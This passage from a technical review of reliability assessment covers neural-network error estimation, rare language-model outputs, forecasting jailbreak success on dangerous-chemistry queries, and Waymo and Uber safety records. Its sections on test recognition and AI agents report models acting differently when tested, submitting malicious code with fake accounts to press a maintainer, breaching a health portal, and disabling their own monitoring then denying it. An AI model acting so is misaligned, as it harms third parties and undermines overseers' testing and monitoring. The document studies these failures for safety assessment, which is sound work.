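This reduction depends heavily on the assumption that the sensors fail independently, which Werling and colleagues make only for a first analysis. Suppose all three sensors fail together in one encounter in 10,000, perhaps because a person steps out from behind a van. The true failure probability is then at least $10^{-4}$, roughly nine times the estimate, and a test of 1,000 encounters has a 90 per cent chance of including no such case.

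### Dividing the input space into cells

A tiny change to an image can alter a network's answer, but an ordinary test records only one result per image. Dong and colleagues developed a reliability model that also accounts for the network's answers on slightly changed versions of each image. It estimates the probability that a classifier gets a random input wrong, which is the classifier's pfd if every input counts as a demand.

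The model divides the space of inputs into $m$ small cells. Let $Op_i$ be the probability that a demand falls in cell $i$, and $\lambda_i$ the probability that the network misclassifies a random input from that cell. The overall probability of misclassification is

$$\lambda=\sum_{i=1}^{m}Op_i\,\lambda_i.$$

If 90 per cent of demands fall in cells with an error rate of 0.1 per cent, and the other 10 per cent in cells with a rate of 5 per cent, $\lambda$ is 0.59 per cent. The less frequently used cells contribute 0.5 percentage points of that total.

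Dong and colleagues demonstrated the method on a challenge set by Siemens Mobility, in which a network has to label points in a square. They divided the square into cells small enough for every point in a cell to have the same correct label. They estimated from the data that points with different labels are at least 0.004013 apart, so they used cells with sides of 0.004, which gave 62,500 cells. To estimate how often demands fall in each cell, they placed a smooth bump over every data point and added up the bumps.

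They then sampled random points in each cell and counted the network's errors. This requires a correct label for the cell, which they took from any data points inside it. If the cell was empty, they used the label that the network itself gave most often. If the data points in a cell disagreed, they cautiously assumed that the network was always wrong there. Finally, they multiplied the two estimates for each cell and added the results. They did the same for two other artificial datasets:

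| Dataset | Ordinary test error | Plain average of cell error rates | Estimate weighted by use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens challenge | 1.80% | 0.30% | 0.49% |
| Sparse data | 8.00% | 0.80% | 0.83% |
| Dense data | 0.79% | 0.47% | 0.52% |

In the Siemens challenge, the weighted estimate is higher than the plain average because most errors occur near the boundary between the two labels, where demands are also most common.

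The gap between the estimates and the ordinary test error is harder to accept. Dong and colleagues take it as a sign that the networks are robust. But they also assume that the data represent the operational profile, and if so, the ordinary test error already estimates the same probability. The treatment of empty cells may explain part of the gap. If a network is wrong throughout an empty cell, the vote makes its wrong answer the correct label, so the cell counts as free of errors.

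The published confidence limits also need to be read with care. For the Siemens challenge, the 97.5 per cent upper limit is 0.4899 per cent, barely above the estimate of 0.4891 per cent. Applying the paper's formula to its reported variance gives a limit of about 0.88 per cent. The published limit is consistent with the formula only if the reported variances are actually standard deviations.

Images have far too many cells to examine one by one. Dong and colleagues therefore trained another network to compress each image into a few numbers, eight for handwritten digits and 16 for small colour photographs. They estimated the operational profile from the compressed images and examined a sample of cells. Errors within a cell can be too rare for random sampling to find, so they used *multilevel splitting*. This method starts with random inputs, keeps the tenth that come closest to causing an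 error, makes varied copies of them and repeats. Each round reduces the estimated probability of an error about tenfold. For the cell around one digit, the estimate was about $6\times10^{-19}$.

They compared networks with ordinary training and networks with *adversarial training*, in which developers train on images altered to cause errors:

| Images | Training | Ordinary test error | Cell-based estimate |
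|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Ordinary | 2.4% | 0.047% |
| Digits | Adversarial | 2.1% | 0.018% |
| Photographs | Ordinary | 8.5% | 31.5% |
| Photographs | Adversarial | 16.3% | 9.7% |

For the photographs, the ordinarily trained network does better on the ordinary test, but the other network does better on the cell-based estimate. To decide which result to rely on, an assessor needs to know what the images will look like in use. The cell-based estimate assumes that inputs are spread evenly within a cell, which here means random noise of up to a tenth of the full range on every colour value. If the camera produces much cleaner images, the ordinary test is probably the better guide.

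Dong and colleagues also tried the method on a simulated underwater vehicle that recognises pipes, gas tanks and other objects. They wanted to base its acceptable failure rate on the record of human divers and remote operators, but such data are scarce. Adversarial training improved the vehicle's estimated reliability, but they found that the same training could make reliability worse on a real wheeled robot that reads five traffic signs. The robot's average precision, a detection score with a maximum of 1, fell from 0.99 to 0.80, and for the one-way sign it fell to 0.52. For a decision tree with 11 inputs that predicts how severe COVID-19 will be in cancer patients, they report an estimate equivalent to the one from 100,000 random samples.

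Of the model's seven assumptions, the vote in empty cells seems the most dangerous. Dong and colleagues concede that it is a strong assumption if the network performs very badly in some regions. If the data contain nobody carrying a large parcel, and the network consistently overlooks such people, the vote would label their cells "empty road". The model would then count every missed person as a correct answer, hiding the kind of fault an assessor would most want a test to reveal.

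### Outputs too rare to sample

By the 3-in-$n$ rule, it takes three billion trials to show that a failure happens less than once in a billion demands. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) looked for ways to estimate such probabilities from far fewer trials. They used three small language models, with one, two and four layers, and gave them eight kinds of random text, such as fragments of Python code or strings of Spanish words. The models always chose the most probable next token (a word or part of a word). The rare event was the choice of one particular token.

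Wu and Hilton first ran about 4.3 billion random inputs of each kind to measure how often each token appeared. They selected 256 tokens with probabilities between $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-5}$, and gave each estimation method a budget equivalent to 65,536 runs. An ordinary random sample of that size has about a 1 in 15,000 chance of containing a given token at the bottom of the range. Even the frequency measured in the first runs, which serves as the true value, rests on about four occurrences for such a token.

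One approach, *importance sampling*, changes the distribution of the text so that the rare token appears more often, then corrects for the change. Let $p(x)$ be the probability of an input in the original text and $g(x)$ its probability in the altered text. The estimate is the average, over altered inputs, of

$$\frac{p(x)}{g(x)}\times\begin{cases}1 & \text{if the model outputs the rare token}\\0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

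An input that is a thousand times more likely in the altered text counts as a thousandth of an occurrence. The method is efficient if the alteration produces inputs that trigger the token. If it produces none, the estimate is zero, which an assessor could mistake for evidence that the failure cannot happen.

Wu and Hilton's other approach, *activation extrapolation*, works without finding a triggering input. In the best version, they recorded the model's final internal state for each sample and split it into two parts. They then combined every first part with every second part, turning 65,536 real states into 4.3 billion artificial ones. Their estimate was the share of these that would produce the rare token. This works only if the two parts vary independently. Importance sampling gave better estimates than extrapolation in their experiments. A simpler version of extrapolation that fitted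 a bell curve was hardly better than guessing the same probability for every token.

Before ranking the methods, Wu and Hilton adjusted each one's raw estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, partly to deal with estimates of zero. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, object that nobody would know the true probabilities in a real assessment. They propose a score that can handle zeros without this adjustment, and a method that applies multilevel splitting to the model's internal states.

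The best method depends on how much worse it is to underestimate a risk than to overestimate it. Wu and Hilton's scale penalizes an estimate by 6.7 points if it is ten times too low and by 1.4 points if it is ten times too high. Parulekar and Liu found that extrapolation by recombining states can score best on such a scale because it tends to overestimate. With more symmetrical penalties, their own method did better on the one-layer and four-layer models and about equally well on the two-layer model. An assessor worried about a catastrophe would normally prefer to overestimate.

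Both studies are far from a real safety assessment because they used tiny models and single-token outputs. A developer could block a single dangerous token, and Wu and Hilton say that the behaviour people worry about probably involves long answers or interaction with the outside world.

### Extrapolating from the worst queries

Jones and colleagues work with full-sized models and more realistic queries. A language model usually chooses its words partly at random, so it might refuse a dangerous request 9,999 times and comply once. The researchers call the chance that a query produces the unwanted behaviour its *elicitation probability*. Testers can calculate this chance for a specific dangerous sentence from the model's word probabilities, even if the model has never produced that sentence.

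The worst query in a large collection is usually worse than the worst in a small one. Let $Q(n)$ be the elicitation probability that only one query in $n$ exceeds. Jones and colleagues found that $-\ln Q(n)$ tends to fall as a power of $n$, which is a straight line on logarithmic axes. They fit the line to the ten highest elicitation probabilities in a test and extend it to the number of queries expected in use.

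For example, suppose that $Q(100)$ is $10^{-6}$ and $Q(1{,}000)$ is $10^{-4}$. Ten times as many queries reduced the exponent from 6 to 4. If each further tenfold increase also multiplies the exponent by two thirds, the next exponents are about 2.67 and 1.78. The forecast is then about 1 in 460 for the worst of 10,000 queries and about 1 in 60 for the worst of 100,000. A test of 1,000 queries would probably have shown no failure.

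Jones and colleagues tested the method on Claude models from 2024. They chose 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances and had another model write 100,000 queries designed to extract instructions for each one. From samples of 100 to 1,000 queries, they forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the truth 72 per cent of the time. The average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been far off. The forecasts were too low in 34 per cent of cases, compared with 72 per cent for a method that fitted a bell curve to the whole sample.

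Measuring the probability of a specific sentence misses answers that give the same instructions in other words, so in a smaller experiment the researchers sampled complete answers and checked for a keyword, such as "bleach" in answers about chlorine gas. Their forecasts of whether the worst elicitation probability would exceed one half were right 75 per cent of the time. They also had some success forecasting how developers' instructions might lead a model to choose power-seeking answers to multiple-choice questions.

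Small elicitation probabilities add up when there are many queries. If query $i$ has an elicitation probability $p_i$ and the model answers each query once, the chance of at least one failure is

$$1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i).$$

If each query independently has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a failure, the chance of at least one failure in a million queries is 63 per cent.

These forecasts extend at most three orders of magnitude beyond the test, and they assume that future queries come from the same distribution as the test queries. Attackers who learn from earlier refusals would break that assumption. The forecasts also start from elicitation probabilities above zero, so they cannot support a claim that the model has no fault. They are useful for estimating how soon a known kind of failure is likely to appear and deciding whether that is acceptable.

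### Models that recognise a test

Every calculation so far assumes that performance in a test is a fair guide to performance in use. A capable language model may undermine this assumption by behaving differently when it picks up clues that it is being tested, such as invented names or an unusually tidy problem. Such clues are technically a difference between the test and the operational profile, but an unusual one, because they may be too slight for the testers to notice.

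To see the effect on the statistics, suppose a model recognises a share $s$ of test demands and always behaves well on those, but never mistakes a real demand for a test. Only the other $(1-s)n$ trials carry information about its behaviour in use. The 95 per cent bound after a clean test becomes

$$q\le\frac{3}{(1-s)\,n}.$$

With 1,000 trials and $s = 0.9$, the bound is 3 per cent instead of 0.3 per cent. If the model recognises every test, the trials give no bound.

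In 2025, Joe Needham and colleagues studied how well AI models can recognise tests. They gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets, some from tests and some from real use, and asked how likely each was to come from a test. On a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83 and the human comparison group scored 0.92. Much more capable models have appeared since. The experiment measured only recognition, which does not necessarily change how a model behaves.

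During testing at AISI in July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). AISI had asked the model to retrieve protected data from a simulated computer network. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that it runs such tests under deliberately permissive conditions, with internet access and with some safety filters turned off. In the most serious case, which AISI examines in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. No real-world harm resulted.

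Nine such runs are more than enough to refute a claim that the model always stays within its authorised limits. If the runs are treated as independent trials, they suggest a failure rate between about 11 and 35 per cent for that task and those settings. They do not give the rate in ordinary use, where the safeguards are on and the tasks differ.

The model's stated belief that it was in a simulation is a poor explanation of the failures. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) examined this explanation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* by replaying the task in simulation. The model often did conclude in its reasoning that the people it was attacking were part of the test, but for invalid reasons. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. AISI found that telling the model the target was a real, unrelated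 person did not lower the rate of attacks. Järviniemi and colleagues found similar results in models from other developers, and they advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

Good behaviour is harder to interpret when a model may recognise that it is being tested. In AISI's replays, newer Claude models attacked less often, but they also said more often that they were being tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether the improvement came from better training or from the models recognising the test. Either would lower the attack rate, so the rate alone cannot show which is responsible.

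Testers can make the clues that reveal a test less obvious, and some simulated workplaces for coding agents have produced records that the models under test could not reliably tell from real ones. A more capable model might still tell them apart. Wu and Hilton instead suggest defining a distribution of inputs so broad that anything the model could meet in use has some probability, then estimating how likely a catastrophic output is across the whole distribution. So far, the estimation methods work only on much simpler problems.

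### What a clean test adds to $p_{nf}$

Even if none of these problems arises and a network passes a perfectly representative test, the result counts in the Bayesian calculation only as failure-free operation, so in the worst case it leaves $p_{nf}$ unchanged.

A clean test raises $p_{nf}$ only if the assessor has grounds for thinking that a fault would show itself fairly often. If any relevant fault would cause failures on at least a share $q_{min}$ of demands, then

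$$p_{nf}^{\,new}\ \ge\ \frac{p_{nf}}{p_{nf}+(1-p_{nf})(1-q_{min})^n}.$$

If $p_{nf}$ starts at 0.5 and $q_{min}$ is one in a thousand, 3,000 trials without a failure raise $p_{nf}$ to at least 0.95. If $q_{min}$ is one in a million, the same trials raise it only to at least 0.501.

Testing cannot establish $q_{min}$, because a fault that affects a smaller share of demands than any proposed minimum would probably cause no failures during the test. The assessor has to get it from knowledge of how the system works or of which inputs are possible. If a system has only 1,000 equally likely inputs, any fault must affect at least one demand in 1,000, but engineers could then test every input, as Gross and colleagues did for their tiny networks. A small colour photograph made up of 3,072 colour values has about $10^{7{,}400}$ possible versions, and nobody has found a reason why a fault in an image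 classifier should affect more than a tiny share of those a camera will capture.

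## Evidence from systems in use

A system in service meets demands from its real operational profile, so assessors don't have to estimate how often conditions such as rain will occur. It also often meets far more demands than any test could supply. But developers keep changing a system after its release, and many failures go unrecorded. Driverless cars are the best-documented case, because US regulators require their operators to report crashes and one operator also publishes its mileage.

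### Miles needed and miles driven

The conventional requirement of 275 million fatality-free miles comes from a 2016 calculation by Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a US research institute. Americans had about 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles. By the 3-in-$n$ rule, a fleet with no deaths at all would need

$$\frac{3}{1.09\times10^{-8}}\approx 275\text{ million miles}$$

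for 95 per cent confidence that it causes no more deaths than the average driver. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about twelve and a half years. A single death raises the requirement to about 435 million miles.

The smaller figure of 69 million miles, from conservative Bayesian inference, holds only if an assessor is 90 per cent sure beforehand that the car causes about one death in ten billion miles. No current method of inspection, proof or testing could justify that confidence for a car on public roads.

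Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Alphabet, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, close to the larger figure of 275 million. The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, put Waymo's rate at about two million miles a week in October 2025. At that rate, it would have passed 275 million within two weeks.

This does not complete Kalra and Paddock's demonstration. In January 2025 a speeding driver in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo car, and one person died. An assessor looking for faults in the car could reasonably leave that death out, but a comparison with the human average should count it, because that average includes every death, whoever caused it. Waymo says it has not yet driven far enough to compare fatal crashes. At the national average rate, about three deaths would be expected over the same distance with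 human drivers, and there would be a one-in-five chance of one or none.

The calculation also assumes that a single system drove all the miles, but Waymo pools the miles from every software release. If a release stays in service for seven weeks and covers 14 million miles without a death, the 95 per cent upper bound on its death rate is about 21 per 100 million miles, roughly 20 times the human average. Waymo defends pooling by pointing out that researchers do the same for features such as automatic emergency braking, even across manufacturers. Pooling is reasonable for judging what the technology has achieved so far, but it provides weaker evidence about the release now on the road.

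### Crash rates and their comparison groups

For less severe outcomes, the mileage is ample. Waymo's figures up to June 2026 are:

| Outcome | Waymo crashes per million miles | Human crashes per million miles | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |

The human crash rates come from police crash reports and official mileage estimates for the areas where Waymo operates. Waymo's researchers count only passenger vehicles and leave out freeways. Because crashes are more common in dense districts, the researchers weight each district by how much Waymo drives there. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), an earlier peer-reviewed journal article, covers 56.7 million miles.

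A US crash that police record involves 1.8 vehicles on average. Dividing crashes by the mileage of all vehicles would therefore make human drivers look almost twice as safe as they are when compared with a fleet whose cars mostly collide with vehicles outside it. Waymo avoids this by counting crashed vehicles, rather than crashes, for both human drivers and its own fleet.

NHTSA estimates that about 32 per cent of injury crashes involving human drivers go unreported to the police, and Waymo raises the human injury rate to allow for this. Without the adjustment, the human rate would be about 2.6 per million miles and the reduction about 74 per cent. Waymo does not adjust the human rates for crashes with airbag deployment or serious injuries.

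The human average still includes drunk drivers and old cars, and the researchers cannot adjust for time of day because official mileage figures are annual averages. The age of the cars seems to matter little. Waymo cites an insurance study of 25 million miles in which its cars had 92 per cent fewer injury claims than human-driven vehicles in general and 90 per cent fewer than recent models.

*Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), an independent comparison by the insurer-funded Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), covers about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024. The researchers read the crash reports and kept only crashes that a person would typically have reported to the police, which left 64 Waymo crashes. Waymo's crash rate was 68 per cent lower than that of human drivers, and its injury-crash rate was 81 per cent lower, close to Waymo's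 own figure. In Austin, Waymo's overall crash rate was 4 per cent higher, but the sample was small.

Differences between the comparison groups are unlikely to explain reductions this large, but the figures provide little evidence about $p_{nf}$. The serious-injury rate is based on about three crashes. Waymo counts crashes regardless of who was responsible, so these may have involved no fault in the cars. The cars may also have a fault that has not yet injured anyone.

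### Faults that the crash rates miss

Waymo's cars have a feature that keeps them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), it caused no known problems with school buses until a software release in August 2025 changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. After that, a car that had stopped for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus, and drove on while the bus's red lights were flashing or its stop arm was out. Waymo received 12 citations for this between 25 September and 14 November, and recalled the software on 3,067 vehicles.

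No car hit anyone, so the fault did not affect the crash rates. But the affected releases had a $p_{nf}$ of zero for the claim "the car always stays stopped for a school bus that is loading children".

More recalls followed in 2026. One concerned cars that could drive onto flooded, higher-speed roads. Another, reported in June, concerned cars that drove past ramp closures into construction sites (Miller, 2026, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*). In November, Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles twice on the same day because cars had entered closed freeway lanes and had failed to stay stopped for police hand signals (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). California had barred Waymo's cars from its freeways days earlier (Sinkewicz, 2026, *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis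 from freeways*).

An assessor can count such a defect as a serious fault even if it has not killed anyone. According to NHTSA, the software in the construction-zone recall could take a car into a closed freeway construction zone and "continue driving at speed". That could kill a road worker, so the affected versions had a $p_{nf}$ of zero even for the narrower claim that they contained no potentially fatal fault.

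### The 2018 Uber crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself in Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road. Investigators from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed what the software had calculated. Radar detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, and the software classed her as a vehicle. Its classifications from the lidar, which measures distances with laser light, then kept changing:

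| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.2 | Other | None |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | None |
| 3.9 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and other | Alternately none and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | None |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown | None, but partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

Each time the classification changed, the software discarded the object's earlier positions, so it treated Herzberg as newly detected and could not use her track to predict that she was crossing. When it finally predicted a collision, it delayed braking for a second, because Uber had added a delay to prevent false alarms from causing sudden stops. The car hit her at 39 miles an hour. The person in the driving seat, whose job was to intervene, was looking at her phone, and the investigators gave this as the main cause.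 They also criticised Uber's safety management.

In Uber's car, confusing a cyclist with a pedestrian was dangerous because of the ordinary code that handled the network's output, even though a car should brake for both. A test that scored each image separately could have recorded a series of minor labelling errors without revealing that the car would fail to brake. An assessor therefore has to attach $p_{nf}$ to the network and that code together, over a sequence of images.

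### AI agents

Much less has been published about the records of AI agents, which carry out tasks by operating computers. By 16 October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (October 2026). Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026) reports that one of the company's agents breached an Australian portal for health-insurance data in June.

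One confirmed breach by a version of an agent reduces that version's $p_{nf}$ to zero for the claim "this agent never enters a system without permission", however confident the assessor was beforehand. A later version could in principle be free of the fault, but if a developer's recent versions have repeatedly broken such a rule, the developer needs a specific reason to expect the next one to keep it.

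A failure rate cannot be calculated from the 19 cases because the number of comparable tasks the agents attempted is unknown. If they had attempted 10,000, the rate would be about 1 in 500. If they had attempted a billion, it would be about 1 in 50 million. IIHS had the same difficulty with driverless cars. It could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo, because the other companies reported crashes but not mileage. In AISI's July test, by contrast, nine of 43 runs included unsanctioned actions, so a rate can be estimated for that test.

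A single total would not be enough for agents, because one that works for a day with internet access and passwords has far more opportunities to break into something than one that summarises a document. A useful record would include the number and length of tasks for each version, the agent's permissions, how the company found the incidents, and which incidents it left out.

### Frequent, rare and unseen failures

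How much a field record can establish depends on how often the event happens. Waymo's crashes give a worked example, if one treats the 271.3 million miles as the record of a single system:

| Event | Number recorded | Plausible rate per 100 million miles (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|
| Crash with any injury | About 182 | 58 to 78 |
| Crash with a serious injury or death | About 3 | 0.2 to 3.2 |
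| A failure never yet seen | 0 | At most 1.1 |

The range for injury crashes is narrow enough to compare cities or detect a change from one year to the next, but for serious injuries the top of the range is about 14 times the bottom. An assessor can still tell from the record that Waymo's rate is well below the human rate of 21 per 100 million miles, but not whether an update has halved or doubled Waymo's rate.

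Developers therefore look for indirect evidence about severe failures. Waymo's researchers reconstructed fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated their own system in place of one of the drivers. The system avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82 per cent when it replaced the other driver. This is useful evidence about the kinds of crash that now kill people, but it cannot reveal dangers that only the new system creates, such as stopping for a school bus and then driving on because of a wrong prediction.

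Near misses are another substitute, since they happen more often than crashes. Bishop and colleagues describe them as one of several "leading indicators" of safety and say that the main concern is how such indicators relate to accidents. A software change could alter that relation, for example by making a car brake more smoothly without making it better at detecting pedestrians.

If a failure has never been seen, the record can only put an upper bound on its rate. The record doesn't show what the failure would be, and the bound is per mile driven, not per encounter with the situations that would trigger the failure. A fleet may have driven 271 million miles and met very few flooded roads.

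### Failures that leave no record

Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) recounts that the first federal investigation into how Waymo's cars behave around school buses followed a video from Atlanta. Because the cars were covering about two million miles a week, NHTSA considered earlier incidents of the same kind highly likely. Many of the later reports came from the school district in Austin, where one bus involved in an incident had cameras that record vehicles passing its stop arms. Without such cameras, the same behaviour could leave no evidence outside the company's own logs.

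Missing records weaken the 3-in-$n$ bound just as an unreliable judge does in a test. If observers notice only one failure in ten, at random, the bound on the rate of a failure that does not appear in Waymo's record rises from 1.1 to 11 per 100 million miles.

Agents can interfere with the record themselves. In October 2026, OpenAI described two cases in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring, and said that one of them then falsely denied doing so (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*). Companies can also delay disclosure. The Australian government learned of the June breach only in September, so an assessor using the public record in August would have counted the period from June as free of that failure.

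Even a complete count of failures can lack necessary detail. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* considers a monitor that either allows a car's planned movement or intervenes. In its example, the monitor makes 50,000 decisions, of which two are needless interventions and two are missed dangers. A log that records only "four failures" does not distinguish between the two types. The paper finds that such data can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions even when an assessor tries to use them cautiously.

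If the monitor brakes and no collision follows, it can be hard to tell whether the braking prevented one or was unnecessary. Someone has to simulate what the car and the other road users would have done without the braking, and the answer depends on the simulation.

### Whether repairs improve a learned system

Waymo's software update to stop its cars from illegally passing school buses shows how hard it can be to tell whether a repair has worked. The company finished installing it on 17 November 2025. Waymo said it believed its cars now handled such situations better than human drivers, but the Austin school district reported five more incidents that month after the software updates, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

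A case from January 2026 had a different immediate cause. According to the preliminary account in NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car stopped for the bus and sent a remote worker a query about whether it was a school bus with active signals. The worker wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past. Five human drivers also passed the bus. To a bystander, the failure would have looked the same as in the earlier cases, but correcting the software's tendency to get out of a bus's way would not have prevented it.

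In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the repair had been adequate. Most of the incidents it had identified happened after the repair, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). The rate may still have fallen, because the faulty behaviour had lasted only about two months before the repair, while the period afterwards included most of a school year. Waymo says it has had no citations since March, Bot Mutiny reports. The later incidents show that the repaired cars could still pass a stopped school bus, so $p_{nf}$ for never doing so was still zero.

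A developer can check a repair quickly by replaying the original failure. After the Tempe crash, Uber ran revised software on the recorded sensor data and told investigators that with it the car would have started braking about four seconds before the impact. This shows that the new software handles that one sequence. It gives little evidence of how the software would handle a different person crossing a different road, and no evidence of whether the changes made it worse in some other situation.

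Confirming in service that a repair worked takes longer, especially if the failure was rare. Waymo's 12 citations came in roughly 14 million miles. To be 95 per cent confident that a repair had cut the rate to a tenth, the company would need to drive about 35 million miles without another citation, which would take 17 weeks at two million miles a week. For a fault that causes one death per 100 million miles, showing the same reduction would take three billion miles, or about 29 years at that pace.

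Restricting where the system operates is often a more dependable repair. According to NHTSA, during the flood recall Waymo used weather controls and map changes to keep cars away from places where fast roads were more likely to flood, while it worked on a final remedy. After the construction-zone recall, it restricted freeway driving. These restrictions remove demands without relying on the software to learn the right response, but they work only if the controls detect the conditions in time.

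Waymo's overall record seems to have improved across many releases. Its safety page gives an earlier total of 34 airbag crashes in 71.1 million miles, 71 per cent below the human rate. Subtracting these from the current totals leaves about 46 crashes in the following 200 million miles, roughly 86 per cent below the human rate. Changes in routes, reporting or the behaviour of other drivers may explain part of this, and the figures cannot be used to separate the effect of repairs from that of other improvements. But during the same period, a release meant to improve prediction introduced the school-bus fault. The crash rate can therefore fall while releases keep introducing new faults, so a falling rate is no reason to assign the next release a high $p_{nf}$.

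Bloomfield and Rushby consider learning by doing appropriate for new technologies where some failures are acceptable, but not for systems that are too important to fail. The operator of a taxi fleet can learn from a dozen traffic citations, but the operator of a reactor's shutdown system needs to find faults before the first failure.

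## Conventional guards and checkable outputs

A reactor's operator can tolerate undiscovered faults in a complicated shutdown program if a second, much simpler system can also trip the reactor. At Sizewell B, for example, the main protection software had to have a pfd no worse than $10^{-3}$, and a hard-wired backup can trip the reactor on its own. Littlewood and Rushby worked out what an assessor can claim for such a pair if the backup may be free of faults. The complicated system needs only a modest pfd, which testing can establish, and only the simple one needs a high $p_{nf}$. A neural network could therefore take the complicated role, with conventional software as its guard, without anyone having to claim that the network is fault-free.

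### Why the two probabilities multiply

Call the network A and the guard B. Either can trip the reactor, so the pair fails on a demand only if both fail. A fault-free guard never fails. For a guard that does have a fault, Littlewood and Rushby make the harshest possible assumption, that it fails on every demand on which A fails. The pair can then fail only if A fails and B is faulty:

$$P(\text{pair fails})\ \le\ P(\text{A fails and B is faulty})=\text{pfd}_A\times(1-p_{nf,B}).$$

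Suppose tests support a pfd of $10^{-3}$ for the network, and scrutiny of the guard justifies a $p_{nf}$ of 0.99. The pair's pfd is then at most $10^{-3}\times0.01=10^{-5}$. Supporting the network's figure takes about 3,000 demands without a failure, whereas showing $10^{-5}$ by testing the whole system would take about 300,000.

Multiplying is legitimate only if the two events are independent. For two programs that both have faults, they usually are not. Imagine that one demand in 100 is hard, that each program fails on a tenth of the hard demands, and that neither fails on the rest. Each program has a pfd of $10^{-3}$, and multiplying gives $10^{-6}$. But both fail together on $0.01\times0.1\times0.1=10^{-4}$ of demands, a hundred times as many, because a failure of one program means that the demand was hard for the other too. The general formula is

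$$\text{pfd}_A\times\text{pfd}_B+\text{Cov}(\theta_A,\theta_B),$$

where $\theta$ is the chance of failure on a particular demand and the covariance measures how far the same demands are hard for both programs. Assessors rarely know the covariance.

Whether the guard contains a fault, by contrast, does not vary from demand to demand, so a demand hard enough to make A fail cannot put a fault into B. If the assessor knows $\text{pfd}_A$ and $p_{nf,B}$, learning that A has just failed therefore does not change the probability that B is faulty.

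Littlewood and Rushby consider a probability of imperfection between $10^{-2}$ and $10^{-4}$ credible for a simple, formally verified guard. The service record of flight software supports a $p_{nf}$ of at most 0.9. Even with that value, the pair's pfd is at most $10^{-4}$, a tenth of the network's alone.

The guard helps more over a long period than on a single demand. If it is fault-free, it prevents every failure it is meant to prevent, so the chance that the pair never fails is at least the guard's probability of being fault-free, $p_{nf,B}$, however unreliable the network is. Confidence bootstrapping can then start from $p_{nf,B}$.

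### Doubts that affect both channels

An assessor does not know the two numbers exactly, and beliefs about them may be linked. If the network fails in a test, the assessor may wonder whether the developers misunderstood the safety requirements, which would also reduce confidence in the guard. Littlewood and Rushby set aside a probability $C$ for such shared faults and assume that, if there is one, the pair fails on every demand:

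$$P(\text{pair fails})\ \le\ C+(1-C)\times\text{pfd}_A\times(1-p_{nf,B}).$$

With $C=10^{-5}$ and the same values as before, the total is about $2\times10^{-5}$. Improving the channels soon stops helping. If the network's pfd and the guard's probability of having a fault were both $10^{-4}$, their product would be $10^{-8}$, but the total would still be about $10^{-5}$.

They take $10^{-5}$ from a limit that British nuclear guidance recommends for claims about common causes of failure. This looks far too low as the probability that both channels share a mistaken requirement, given the requirements faults behind Ariane 5 and the 737 MAX. It is easier to defend as a contribution to the pfd, because a one-in-100 chance of a shared fault that affects one demand in 1,000 also contributes $10^{-5}$. However, that chance of a shared fault lowers the lifetime guarantee by the full one in 100, from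 0.99 to about 0.98.

Littlewood and Povyakalo, in *Conservative reasoning about epistemic uncertainty for the probability of failure on demand*, developed an alternative that does not assume independent beliefs. It multiplies the two claimed bounds and adds the two doubts. An assessor who is 95 per cent sure that the network's pfd is below $10^{-4}$ and 90 per cent sure that the guard's probability of having a fault is below $10^{-4}$ can be 85 per cent sure that the pair's pfd is below $10^{-8}$.

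### An aircraft inside a fence

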